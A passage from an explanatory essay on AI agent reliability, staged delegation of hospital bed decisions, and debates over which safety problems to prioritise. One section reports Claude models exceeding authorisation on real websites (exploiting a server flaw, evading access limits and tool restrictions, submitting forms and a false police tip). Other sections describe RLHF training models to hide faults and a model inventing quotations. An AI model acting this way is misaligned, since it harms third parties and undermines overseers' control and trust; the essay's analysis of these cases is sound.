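| Unrelated tasks | 5% | 55% | 55% |
| Reading charts | 0.5% | 57% | 57% |
| Weighing claims | 5% | 80% | 57% |
| Both | 0.5% | 81% | 80% |

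If the copy trained only in weighing claims decides as well as the doctors while still misreading five values in 100, accurate reading isn't necessary for judgement. If it stays at 57 per cent while the copy with both kinds of training reaches 80, the dependence claim has strong support, because the training in weighing worked only when the model was also trained in reading. With 400 cases, chance would rarely move a score by more than about five points, so it would be an unlikely explanation for a gap of 23. The researchers would still need to repeat the experiment with several models.

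The same study would test the softer version of the reverse claim. If the copy trained to weigh claims also misread less often than the copy trained on unrelated tasks, better judgement would be removing basic errors.

Defenders of the dependence claim could respond to a counterexample by naming a different basic ability, such as comparing percentages. That reply would be reasonable, because an agent must compare percentages to weigh the patients' claims, even when a nurse has verified every record. The researchers would then have to repeat the experiment with training in comparing percentages rather than in reading, and the result could well be different.

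## How much reliability to require before giving a system authority

Suppose an experiment like this shows that an agent can weigh patients' claims well even though it still misreads some charts. According to the permission claim, a hospital that buys the agent should see a record of reliability before giving it authority over important decisions, however good its judgement is.

The permission claim rests on two premises. First, an organisation should hand over an important decision only if it has good reason to expect a result at least as good as it would get otherwise. Second, with current AI systems, that reason has to come largely from a record of reliable behaviour, because nobody can inspect a model and see whether it judges well. Neither premise depends on how AI systems acquire their abilities, so the permission claim can be true even if the dependence claim is false. On its first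 night, the agent may already have better judgement than anyone on the staff, but they can't distinguish it from an agent that only sounds as if it does.

Hospitals give new doctors authority without a long record, but an exam is much better evidence about a person than about a model. Anyone who qualifies in medicine can almost certainly count the beds on a ward, while models that excel in hard exams have failed to count the loops in a tangle. New doctors also start under supervision, and their mistakes affect only their own patients. If a thousand hospitals use the same model, one flaw can lead to bad decisions at all of them in a single night.

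### How many clean trials a record needs

Suppose an agent fails with probability f on each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for f gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result, known as the rule of three, is the approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. An agent with a higher failure rate would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time.

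| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one decision a night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 821 years |

If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the hospital would then need about 47,000 trials to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

The last row of the table is a real target. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial standard whose strictest level requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. Confirming aviation's target of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers can't confirm such figures by trials alone, so they also analyse the design and add backup systems. Nobody can yet analyse a large language model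 in the same way.

Even for self-driving cars, it is hard to build up a long enough record to show reliability. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are no deadlier than American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

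Hospitals can collect trials faster by pooling their records. A hundred hospitals, each making one decision per night, would collect 30,000 trials in 300 nights. But they would all have to keep the same model for those 300 nights, and Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.1 in its October trial and had already moved to Fable 5.2 for its November trial. If every new version restarts the count, no version will be in use long enough to reach 30,000 trials.

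Running the same cases repeatedly is a poor substitute for testing new ones, because repeated runs of a model tend to end the same way. If the agent goes through 1,000 cases 30 times each, it makes 30,000 attempts. But if every repeat of a case ended the same way, the hospital would have only 1,000 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent.

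### When a decision is worth delegating

The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does. Let v be the gain from a right decision, L the loss from a wrong one and p the probability that the agent is right. Delegating a decision is better than doing nothing if pv is greater than (1 − p)L. The same arithmetic determines when an agent should answer a question rather than decline. At 99 per cent accuracy, L must be below 99v. An agent that orders bed linen might save £5 of a nurse's time with each correct order and cost the ward £200 with each wrong one. It is worth using if it is right more than about 97.6 per cent of the time (200/205).

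The hospital never knows p exactly, so a cautious manager would use the lowest value that fits the record, which is 1 − 3/n after n clean trials. The rule then becomes L < (n/3 − 1)v, so 300 clean trials justify delegating decisions where a mistake loses up to 99 times what a success gains. A less cautious manager might use the expected failure rate instead. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, that rate is 1/(n + 2) after n clean trials, and the same 300 trials would justify losses of up to 301 times the gain.

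Both versions compare the agent with doing nothing, but a hospital with one free bed and three patients who need it can rarely do nothing. Suppose a wrong decision about the bed loses 200 times what a right one gains, and the agent is right 99 per cent of the time. Under the rule, the hospital should not let the agent decide. But a doctor who is right 97 per cent of the time would also be excluded, and somebody has to choose a patient. If the agent and the doctor have the same gains and losses, the agent is the better choice whenever it makes fewer mistakes, however large L is.

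The comparison can change if the agent's mistakes are worse than the doctor's. Suppose the doctor's average mistake loses 10v. The agent makes a third as many mistakes, so it does better overall as long as its average mistake loses less than 32v (3 × 10v, plus 2v because it gains v slightly more often). Its average could exceed that if it occasionally gives the bed to a patient who has already gone home.

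The hospital also has to measure the doctors' error rate on the same cases. Experienced professionals disagree with one another far more than their managers expect, so an assumed rate of 3 per cent could be badly wrong.

### Why a clean record is weaker evidence about judgement

These calculations assume that someone can recognise and count failures. A nurse can do that for misread charts, but decisions like the one about the three patients are rare, and nobody has a list of correct answers to check them against.

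On most nights the choice is easy, because only one patient needs the bed or one is clearly the sickest. If one decision in 100 is hard, a record of 3,000 decisions without an error contains about 30 hard ones. That record puts an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the agent's failure rate across all decisions, but its failure rate on the hard ones could still be nearly 10 per cent.

An agent's performance on easy decisions is an imperfect guide to its performance on hard ones. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and discrimination both got modestly worse as tasks got harder, with large differences between models. An agent that reliably flags its doubts on quiet nights may therefore do so less reliably on harder nights, when the doctors most need the warning.

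Outcomes accumulate too slowly to fill the gap. If the 34-year-old gets the bed and survives, the hospital learns little, because that patient had a 70 per cent chance of surviving without it. Leaving out the third patient, the expected number of survivors is 1.10 if the 34-year-old gets the bed (0.90 + 0.20) and 1.15 if the 71-year-old does (0.70 + 0.45). Even if every night were exactly like this one, the hospital would need about 2,200 nights under each policy, or twelve years in total, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would then know only which policy saves more lives, and would still have to decide whether it should have kept its promise to the third patient.

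Doctors can grade decisions much sooner, but they will disagree about some and miss faults in others. If they notice only half of the bad decisions, n decisions with no reported faults give an upper bound of 6/n on the rate of bad decisions, instead of 3/n. If the doctors share the agent's blind spot, such as forgetting to ask how each patient would do without the bed, no number of these decisions will reveal it.

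A good record is therefore necessary but not sufficient for trusting an agent with such decisions. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that organisations could use the scores to justify deploying agents too early. They add that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing aims its users don't share. For example, an agent assigning hospital beds would be highly consistent if it favoured the best-insured patient every night.

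### Advice, approval and acting alone

An organisation can give an agent authority in stages, for example by letting it first advise, then act with a person's approval, and act alone only when its record supports that. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with autonomy, because a person who reviews an agent's work stops many of its mistakes before they take effect. They credit such review with the wide adoption of AI coding assistants, which are far from perfectly reliable. They think an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

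*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a finer scale of five levels, based on the role left to the person. The bed agent could work at any of them.

| The doctor's role | What the bed agent does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Looks up facts when the doctor asks for them |
| Collaborator | Compares the patients together with the doctor, and either can revise the comparison |
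| Consultant | Leads the work and asks the doctor for advice, such as how much the promise should count |
| Approver | Does all the work but needs the doctor's approval before it assigns the bed |
| Observer | Assigns the bed itself, while the doctor can watch and stop it |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A hospital can keep a very capable agent at the first level and choose different levels for different jobs. Under the delegation rule, the linen agent may be ready to act alone years before any agent is ready to assign beds.

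Advising also lets the agent build a record without its mistakes harming anyone. The agent can write down its choice each night before the doctors make theirs, and a panel can review the nights on which they disagreed. The review won't catch mistakes that the agent and the doctors both make.

The value of human approval depends on how carefully the person checks what they approve. Suppose an agent makes a bad recommendation 10 per cent of the time and a doctor catches four out of five of them, so 2 per cent of decisions go wrong. A better agent then replaces it and makes a bad recommendation only 2 per cent of the time. The doctor comes to trust the new agent and catches only one bad recommendation in ten, so 1.8 per cent of decisions go wrong. That is only slightly fewer than before, although the new agent makes one-fifth as many bad recommendations.

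*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports that, in simulated cockpits, people with other tasks to do missed more of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. A hospital could measure this problem among its doctors by occasionally planting a bad AI recommendation and checking whether the doctor stops it, as long as someone else makes sure it never takes effect.

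### What agents did on real websites

Limits on an agent's authority protect people only if the agent keeps to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several ways Claude failed to do so. It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

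Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives more detail about individual cases. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error while using a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the server that would return any file and used it to read the script's own code. It then ran commands through a flaw in that code to finish the calculation. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

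Mythos Preview showed great skill but poor judgement about what it had permission to do, while Haiku made a basic mistake. Both models did something on a real website that nobody had authorised. A hospital deciding how much access to give an agent has to worry about both kinds of failure, and testing for one won't reveal the other.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. The earlier incidents had a related cause. In its September assessment, Anthropic identified two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

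A clean record can include failures that nobody has found yet, as a third case from the October account shows. On 18 July, while working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The tip went to spam and did no further damage, but Anthropic discovered it only on 28 September, so a count of failures made in August would have missed it. The police department called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

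Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In effect, it lowered its agents' level of authority after finding that their record was worse than it had looked.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Leaders of AI companies disagree about how much authority to give an agent with an excellent record. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI far more intelligent than people. Their reasoning resembles the delegation rule. Once AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, they consider it irrational, or even unethical, to refuse it control. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, which they think should replace human drivers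 once statistics show that the cars are safer.

The article also drew on remarks that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in February. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that he said people will "really want to turn it over" to AI where lives and safety are at stake. Mills notes that Amodei has also described many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

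Rivals had already argued the other side. On 22 November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency and control is "a terrible sales pitch". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" at a conference the same month.

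Amodei rejected Axios's report within hours. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints his full reply, which separates governing society from completing tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared government by AI with autocracy and said that even if autocrats made better decisions, which he doubts, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He called his view on tasks mixed. He expects automation to save many lives, but thinks it may need limits where it threatens jobs or lets AI build its own successors without meaningful supervision. Axios told Castro that it stood by its reporting.

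Amodei's argument about governing limits the permission claim. If people should govern themselves even when a machine would govern better, no number of clean trials can justify handing government over. The delegation rule omits this objection because it counts only the gains and losses from decisions. The case for self-driving cars doesn't refute it either, since few people think choosing when to brake is part of governing themselves.

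The bed decision is harder to classify. Assigning a bed is a task, but setting a rule about whether promises outweigh years of life is a small act of government, and patients may reasonably want that rule set by people they can hold to account. A hospital could have its staff decide how much each kind of claim should count and let the agent apply their policy. Unusual cases that the policy doesn't cover would go to a doctor.

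Altman's and Amodei's stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. Both oppose letting AI govern, and both run companies that sell increasingly autonomous agents. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accuses unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control without making different products.

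### Microsoft's draft code

In September, Microsoft proposed a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that requires its models to stay within their authorised scope and respect any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut them down. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) explains that the code takes precedence over the policies of the business that runs a model, which in turn take precedence over the user's instructions. Neither the business nor the user can switch off the requirements for human control.

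The draft also changes what counts as success. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model must fail a task if it can finish only by breaking a rule. Microsoft accepts a narrower system in return for control. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* adds that any violation of the code would count as a failure. By that standard, Mythos Preview's run on the university server would be a failure even though it completed the calculation. Scoring it as a success would reward the persistence that caused the trouble.

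Being able to stop an agent reduces the loss from its mistakes, but not the number it makes. Suppose a mistake loses 99 times what a success gains. The agent must then be right more than 99 per cent of the time for its gains to outweigh its losses. If staff can notice and reverse nine out of ten mistakes without any loss, the average loss per mistake falls to 9.9 times the gain, and the agent needs to be right only about 91 per cent of the time. This helps a great deal when a patient is put in the wrong bed and can be moved in minutes, but not when a patient dies before anyone notices the mistake.

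Microsoft has not trained its current models on the code, but it plans to publish a revised version that will guide development from 2027. Microsoft will need a record of trials to find out whether a model trained on the code reliably stops when it meets an obstacle.

### What waiting costs

Requiring a long record can also do harm. Suppose doctors at 100 hospitals make a bad decision about a bed 5 per cent of the time, and an agent would make one 3 per cent of the time. If the hospitals spend 300 nights collecting 30,000 trials while the doctors keep deciding, the doctors will make about 600 more bad decisions than the agent would have made. If the standard allows one mistake in 10,000, or three in total, the agent will still fail with about 900, and the doctors would fail with about 1,500.

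A standard based on the alternative, the doctors' 5 per cent rate of bad decisions, would be much quicker to apply. About 630 trials would give the hospitals an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent's rate is lower. A hundred hospitals could collect those in a week, though the trials would result in about 13 extra bad decisions.

Kalra and Groves (2017) made this argument about self-driving cars in *The Enemy of Good*. They simulated many possible futures and compared introducing the cars when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Introducing them early saved more lives in nearly all of the futures, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

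This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection where failures are easy to count. Cars drive billions of miles, and nobody disputes whether a crash happened. The argument applies well to an agent that reads charts, but less well to weighing patients' claims, because the hospitals would first have to agree on which decisions were bad. The 3 and 5 per cent in the example presuppose that agreement.

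Letting an agent act alone can also weaken the skills of the people who would otherwise do the work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. But a hospital that may have to take authority back from its agent has good reason to keep its doctors in practice, for example by having them decide about the bed themselves on some nights.

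## Which problems researchers should work on first

A hospital can wait for a better agent, but developers have to decide what to improve. Suppose a company has ten researchers and a year to improve its bed agent, which misreads 5 per cent of values. The researchers could reduce these errors or work on how the agent weighs patients' claims. According to the priority claim, they should fix the misreadings before working on advanced judgement.

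Most of the debate about which problems to work on first concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Researchers disagree about whether solving today's problems prepares them for the problems of more powerful systems or just brings those systems into use sooner.

### What easy problems teach

In 2023 Paul Christiano published a defence of his early work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they will like. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

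Christiano had always expected simple versions of this method to run into trouble, because people can't always tell whether an answer is good. But he argued that it is hard to make progress on such problems before somebody has put a basic solution into practice. A researcher who warns that models will learn to mislead their raters can't demonstrate the problem until somebody trains a model on ratings. Training one also shows which of the predicted failures happen. More ambitious proposals reuse the same parts. For example, one proposal has two AI systems debate in front of a person, and the developers still need a way to train them on a small number of expensive human verdicts.

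The bed agent shows how a basic fault can hide a deeper one. If it misreads 5 per cent of values and uses forty of them per decision, about 87 per cent of its decisions contain at least one misreading (1 − 0.95^40). A researcher who sees a bad recommendation can't easily tell whether the agent misread the values or weighed them badly. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, only 4 per cent of decisions contain a misreading, so faults in weighing are easier to see. However, the researcher could get the same benefit today by giving the agent typed records that a nurse has verified.

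Present problems also give faster feedback. A team that changes how an agent reads charts can find out the same afternoon whether the change worked. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Christiano wrote with five other researchers, helped to establish this way of working. Much of the discussion of AI risk at the time concerned hypothetical superintelligent machines, but the paper described accidents that researchers could study on a small scale in the systems they already had. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it, or cover up a mess so that it can no longer see it.

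*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives four reasons why people might never know whether they had reduced the risk from advanced AI. *Eli's shortform feed* says that people who take on the biggest problems often don't fail visibly, so they learn less than they would from a narrow project.

Experience with present systems may not apply to future ones, though. Reliability engineers start from a specification of what a system should do, and *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* points out that nobody could have written one for Jeff Bezos when he founded Amazon in 1994. A commenter on that piece replies that AI companies do write specifications for their models, and that these get longer as the models improve. That trend has become less clear since OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style.

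Christiano himself found one argument against the early work fairly compelling, namely that researchers could have waited for larger models and worked on something else in the meantime. He had expected the more ambitious methods to start working on quite small models, but was off by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work did not go well even with GPT-3.

### Dai's argument about hidden problems

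In November 2025 Wei Dai, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argued that solving present problems can do harm. Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. The argument has three premises:

1. Leaders are unlikely to release a powerful system while a problem they can see remains unsolved.
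2. Solving such a problem therefore brings the release forward.
3. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the problems that leaders can't see, and these won't hold it back.

For example, most companies wouldn't release a model that says it wants to exterminate humanity or that helps terrorists build biological weapons. Dai at first gave no examples of hidden problems, because readers who don't understand a problem tend to dismiss it. A follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, lists about 25. They include the risks that people will change for the worse when AI gives them great power and that AI systems will manipulate people without anyone intending it.

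Misread charts are a very visible problem. Suppose a hospital refuses to buy the bed agent because of them, and the company fixes them. The hospital now lets the agent assign beds, and nobody notices that its choices ignore how each patient would do without one. If it chooses worse than the doctors did, the fix harms patients even though it improved the agent. If the agent had kept misreading charts, the doctors would have kept assigning beds, and somebody might have found the other fault before the agent took over.

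Dai concludes that work on visible problems has little or even negative value for reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe). Making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution. It may even be better than working on the solution, since companies are unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem they don't recognise. Once leaders understand a problem, researchers should consider moving to one that is still hidden.

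Dai anticipates Christiano's defence and restates it as the claim that solving a less visible problem, such as aligning systems that people can't supervise directly, may depend on first solving a more visible one, such as aligning current models. This is like the dependence claim, but about researchers' knowledge instead of a system's abilities. Dai doubts the details of this dependency and would also ask Christiano whether there are even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

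### Do leaders wait, and do fixes backfire?

Several readers rejected the first premise. One commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if somebody had clearly shown a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that the argument then applies to whichever problems do hold back a release.

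Leaders seem willing to wait for some problems to be solved but not others. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos was extremely good at breaking into software. According to *AI #163*, Anthropic gave the model to cybersecurity companies so that they could repair the world's critical software before anyone decided what to do next. But a reader of Dai's post thought it very unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because of a mediocre model specification. The reader had in mind the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join the company, and argued that without his work the specification would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

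John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agreed with much of Dai's conclusion, but he worries less about lost time than about fixes that make hidden problems worse. His main example is RLHF. *Counterarguing johnswentworth on RL from human feedback* reconstructs his argument that RLHF trains a model to do what looks good to its reviewers, so a badly aligned model may learn to hide its faults, and researchers may then conclude that they have solved the problem. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related point in 2024. RLHF uses a second model to score how good an answer looks to people, which is only a stand-in for whether it solves the problem, and the model being trained soon learns to exploit the difference.

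If the hospital's doctors rate the bed agent's recommendations but, like the agent, don't consider how patients would do without the bed, they will reward recommendations that ignore this question. Further training will make the agent's explanations more persuasive and the omission harder to spot.

*Counterarguing johnswentworth on RL from human feedback* replies that whether models trained with RLHF learn to deceive people is a question for experiments. Christiano added that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or let weak reviewers do the rating and have stronger ones check the results. He thought RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of models misleading people. He also doubted that leaving shallow problems unsolved would force anyone to find deep solutions, because developers would use another quick fix.

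A third reply is that Dai's reasoning would rule out far too much. If nobody should make an improvement when they expect others to respond badly to it, engineers should leave faults in car brakes so that people drive less. Christiano compared a similar argument to opposing a better tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against taxation. Dai answered that people who build more capable AI could defend their work in the same way, since it is also harmful only if somebody releases the result too early or fails to secure it.

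Other readers thought that a problem becomes solvable partly by becoming visible. Once a fault shows up in real systems, researchers can run experiments on it, so the best time to work on it may be just after it becomes visible. Trying to solve a half-understood problem can also help others understand it. Failed attempts can be useful too, because a defence that attackers defeat every time gives people a good reason to be cautious.

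Whether a problem is visible also depends on who is looking. A comment on Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* quotes a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety. Shlegeris imagines a company that is close to building AI powerful enough to transform the world, with less careful rivals not far behind, and asks what technical research done now would improve the company's plan. The commenter takes this to mean working on problems that companies don't see yet but will see by the time they need the answers. On this reading, Shlegeris and Dai disagree mainly about which problems companies will notice in time, and Dai expects them to miss many of the philosophical ones.

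### A model of the timing

The disagreement depends on whether fixing a visible problem shortens the work on a hidden problem by more than it brings forward the release of a powerful system. Suppose companies will release the system in T months, and researchers need H months to solve the hidden problem. Researchers have a margin of T − H months, and they finish in time if H is no greater than T. If the fix brings the release forward by x months, and what researchers learn from it shortens their work on the hidden problem by y months, the margin becomes (T − x) − (H − y), a change of y − x. The fix therefore helps if y is greater than x.

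Let T be 60 months and H be 66, so that without the fix the solution arrives six months late.

| The fix | x | y | Solution arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 0 | 0 | 6 months late |
| Teaches a lot, and few companies were waiting for it | 2 | 7 | 1 month late |
| Teaches little, and companies were waiting for it | 5 | 1 | 10 months late |

In practice nobody knows H. If it could be anything from 40 to 80 months, with every value equally likely, researchers have a 50 per cent chance of finishing by month 60, and each month of margin adds 2.5 percentage points. The fix in the second row raises their chance to 62.5 per cent, and the fix in the third row lowers it to 40 per cent.

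The replies to Dai change the numbers in this model. If there is only a 20 per cent chance that leaders would have waited for the fix in the third row, the fix brings the release forward by an average of one month instead of five, and it breaks even. Wentworth objects that y can be negative, because a fix that hides faults makes the hidden problem take longer to solve. In that case the fix does harm even if no company was waiting for it.

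Dai's remedy, making the hidden problem visible, also depends on leaders' willingness to wait. If they wait for the problem to be solved, the release moves from month 60 to month 66 and the solution arrives in time. If there is only a 20 per cent chance that they wait, the remedy has only a 20 per cent chance of working. The more likely leaders are to ignore visible problems, the less risky it is to fix those problems, and the less it helps to expose new ones.

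Both x and y are smaller if somebody else would soon have made the same fix. If a rival team would have finished the fix two months later, it brings the release forward by at most two months, and researchers learn its lessons only two months earlier. Christiano thought companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially.

Christiano has also made rough guesses about x. He thought his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, and that the release of ChatGPT, which used RLHF, had brought it forward by one to four weeks. A critic who blamed RLHF for much of ChatGPT's success put the figure at 8 to 16 weeks. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate of y, so people who agree about x can still disagree about whether the work helped.

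The model also leaves out the direct benefits of a fix. Dai was considering only existential risk, but better chart reading could save hospital patients this year who would otherwise die because of misread blood values. For a modest tool like a chart reader, that benefit is probably much larger than any effect on when superintelligence arrives.

### AI systems that will help to decide

Another argument for starting on judgement early is that AI systems will soon help people decide what to do next. Companies already use AI in research, and they may ask it whether a safety plan is sound or how to weigh the interests of future people. If its judgement is poor when they do, the errors will affect later decisions.

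*Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists AI's philosophical competence among the neglected problems. Dai thinks AI systems need it both to help with safety research and to avoid catastrophic philosophical mistakes once they are more capable than people. Dai also hopes that AI advisers could one day explain the other neglected problems to leaders, but they could do so only if they were good at philosophy.

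Carlsmith argues that AI systems will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them in advance, so they will have to reason about these questions in ways that people would endorse. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) separates research that experiments can check from conceptual research, where people mostly have to judge whether the arguments are good. Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be harder to hand over to AI safely, but hopes that automating the experimental kind will help. Like Christiano's plan, his uses progress on checkable work to prepare for work that nobody can check.

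In 2024 the research group AI Impacts offered $25,000 in prizes for essays on how to automate wisdom and philosophy. The organisers reasoned that as AI automates more kinds of thinking, people's choices will come to depend on how well it thinks about difficult questions. Anthropic found in experiments that training in ethical judgement can carry over to new situations, so early work on this is at least possible.

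It may not be possible to make an AI system better at philosophy without making it more capable in general. In the discussion under *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a reader is unsure whether developers could improve a system's philosophical competence faster than its other abilities, because philosophy requires precise reasoning and noticing one's own confusion, which are useful for almost everything. In the timing model, such work might have a large x. Dai agrees that this is a major risk and adds two more: there may not be enough time, and it is much easier to make a system look philosophically competent than to make it so. Dai would therefore prefer to pause AI development, and treats better philosophy in AI as part of a backup plan.

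Other readers would leave most philosophical questions until later. If people can still correct a powerful AI system after they build it, they can take their time over ethics and ask the system for help. Many of these questions also matter only if AI becomes almost unimaginably capable, and by then it may be better than people at answering them. As a test of importance, one reader suggested that the longer a problem has been around without anyone clearly describing how it could cause a catastrophe, the less likely it is to cause one.

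This is a sensible way to shorten Dai's list, but the AI that people plan to consult will still need judgement. If two AI advisers disagree about how much a promise to a patient should count, the hospital has no known correct answer to check them against. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) likewise rejects the hope that an "AI scientist" will solve AI safety. METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is another reason not to assume that good advice will be available when people need it.

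Basic reliability matters for such advisers too. A commenter on Dai's post asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to analyse the discussion, and the model's analysis included a reply by Christiano that did not exist. After the commenter corrected this, the next response contained an apology and a promise to stick to the real discussion, but also invented contributions from three other researchers. The commenter still found the result "rather insightful". One of the invented replies made a good case that work on visible problems is sometimes the only way to learn about hidden ones. A reader could use that argument after checking it, but anyone who wanted to know what the researchers thought would have been badly misled.

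### Who already pays

Whether another researcher should work on reliability also depends on how many people companies already employ to do it. A hospital that tries two bed agents for a month will probably notice which one misreads more charts and buy the other. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to reduce misreadings, even if no government or charity funds the work.

Suppose companies spend £100 million a year on chart reading and £1 million on testing how agents weigh patients' claims, and each doubling of spending in either field produces one unit of progress. A charity with £1 million could double the spending on testing and gain one unit, or add the money to chart reading and gain only 0.014 units (log₂ 1.01). It should choose chart reading only if a unit of progress there is worth about 70 times as much.

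Buyers pay only for the reliability they can see. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 decisions, a hospital that uses it for one decision a night will wait about 27 years, on average, to see one. Buyers also have little reason to pay for preventing harm to other people. For example, when Claude took unauthorised actions on websites, the sites' owners were not the people who had set it to work. Buyers can also reward the wrong visible changes, because people often prefer answers that sound sure.

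Buyers will pay for some kinds of judgement as well. A company that uses AI to plan a product launch will notice if the plans keep failing. It is much less likely to notice if an AI adviser gives plausible but shallow answers to ethical questions, which is Dai's worry. Markets therefore neglect some research on reliability and some on judgement. Public and charitable funders would choose better by asking whether buyers would notice a fault than by asking whether the task is basic or advanced.

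Some funders and researchers already look for neglected work. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus have founded a nonprofit called Sequent. It plans to pursue several under-resourced approaches to making superintelligent AI safe, because its founders think "alignment is not on track". Dai would also like more philosophers to join the effort. In an exchange under *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai suggests they should mostly explain the philosophical problems to AI researchers, leaders and the public, since solving them directly is very hard. Few of these philosophers could have helped fix a chart reader, so their work on judgement takes almost nothing away from work on reliability.

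Funding neglected research doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. One reader of Dai's follow-up argued that companies would refuse even a complete solution to ethics, because they adopt only the profitable parts of alignment research. Another replied that every leader would accept a way to keep control of AI, since losing control would kill them too. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* similarly suggested that AI companies and outside safety researchers want much the same things and disagree mainly about the facts. If so, better evidence could change what companies do, but if the first reader is right, their financial incentives would have to change too.

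A government could do some of both by testing bed agents on 30,000 difficult cases, far more than any one hospital could collect, and publishing how often each agent ignores a patient's chances without the bed. This would give hospitals a reason to avoid the worst agents and companies a reason to improve them. Dai's warning would still apply, because hospitals would adopt the improved agents sooner, even though they might have faults that the government had not thought to test for.
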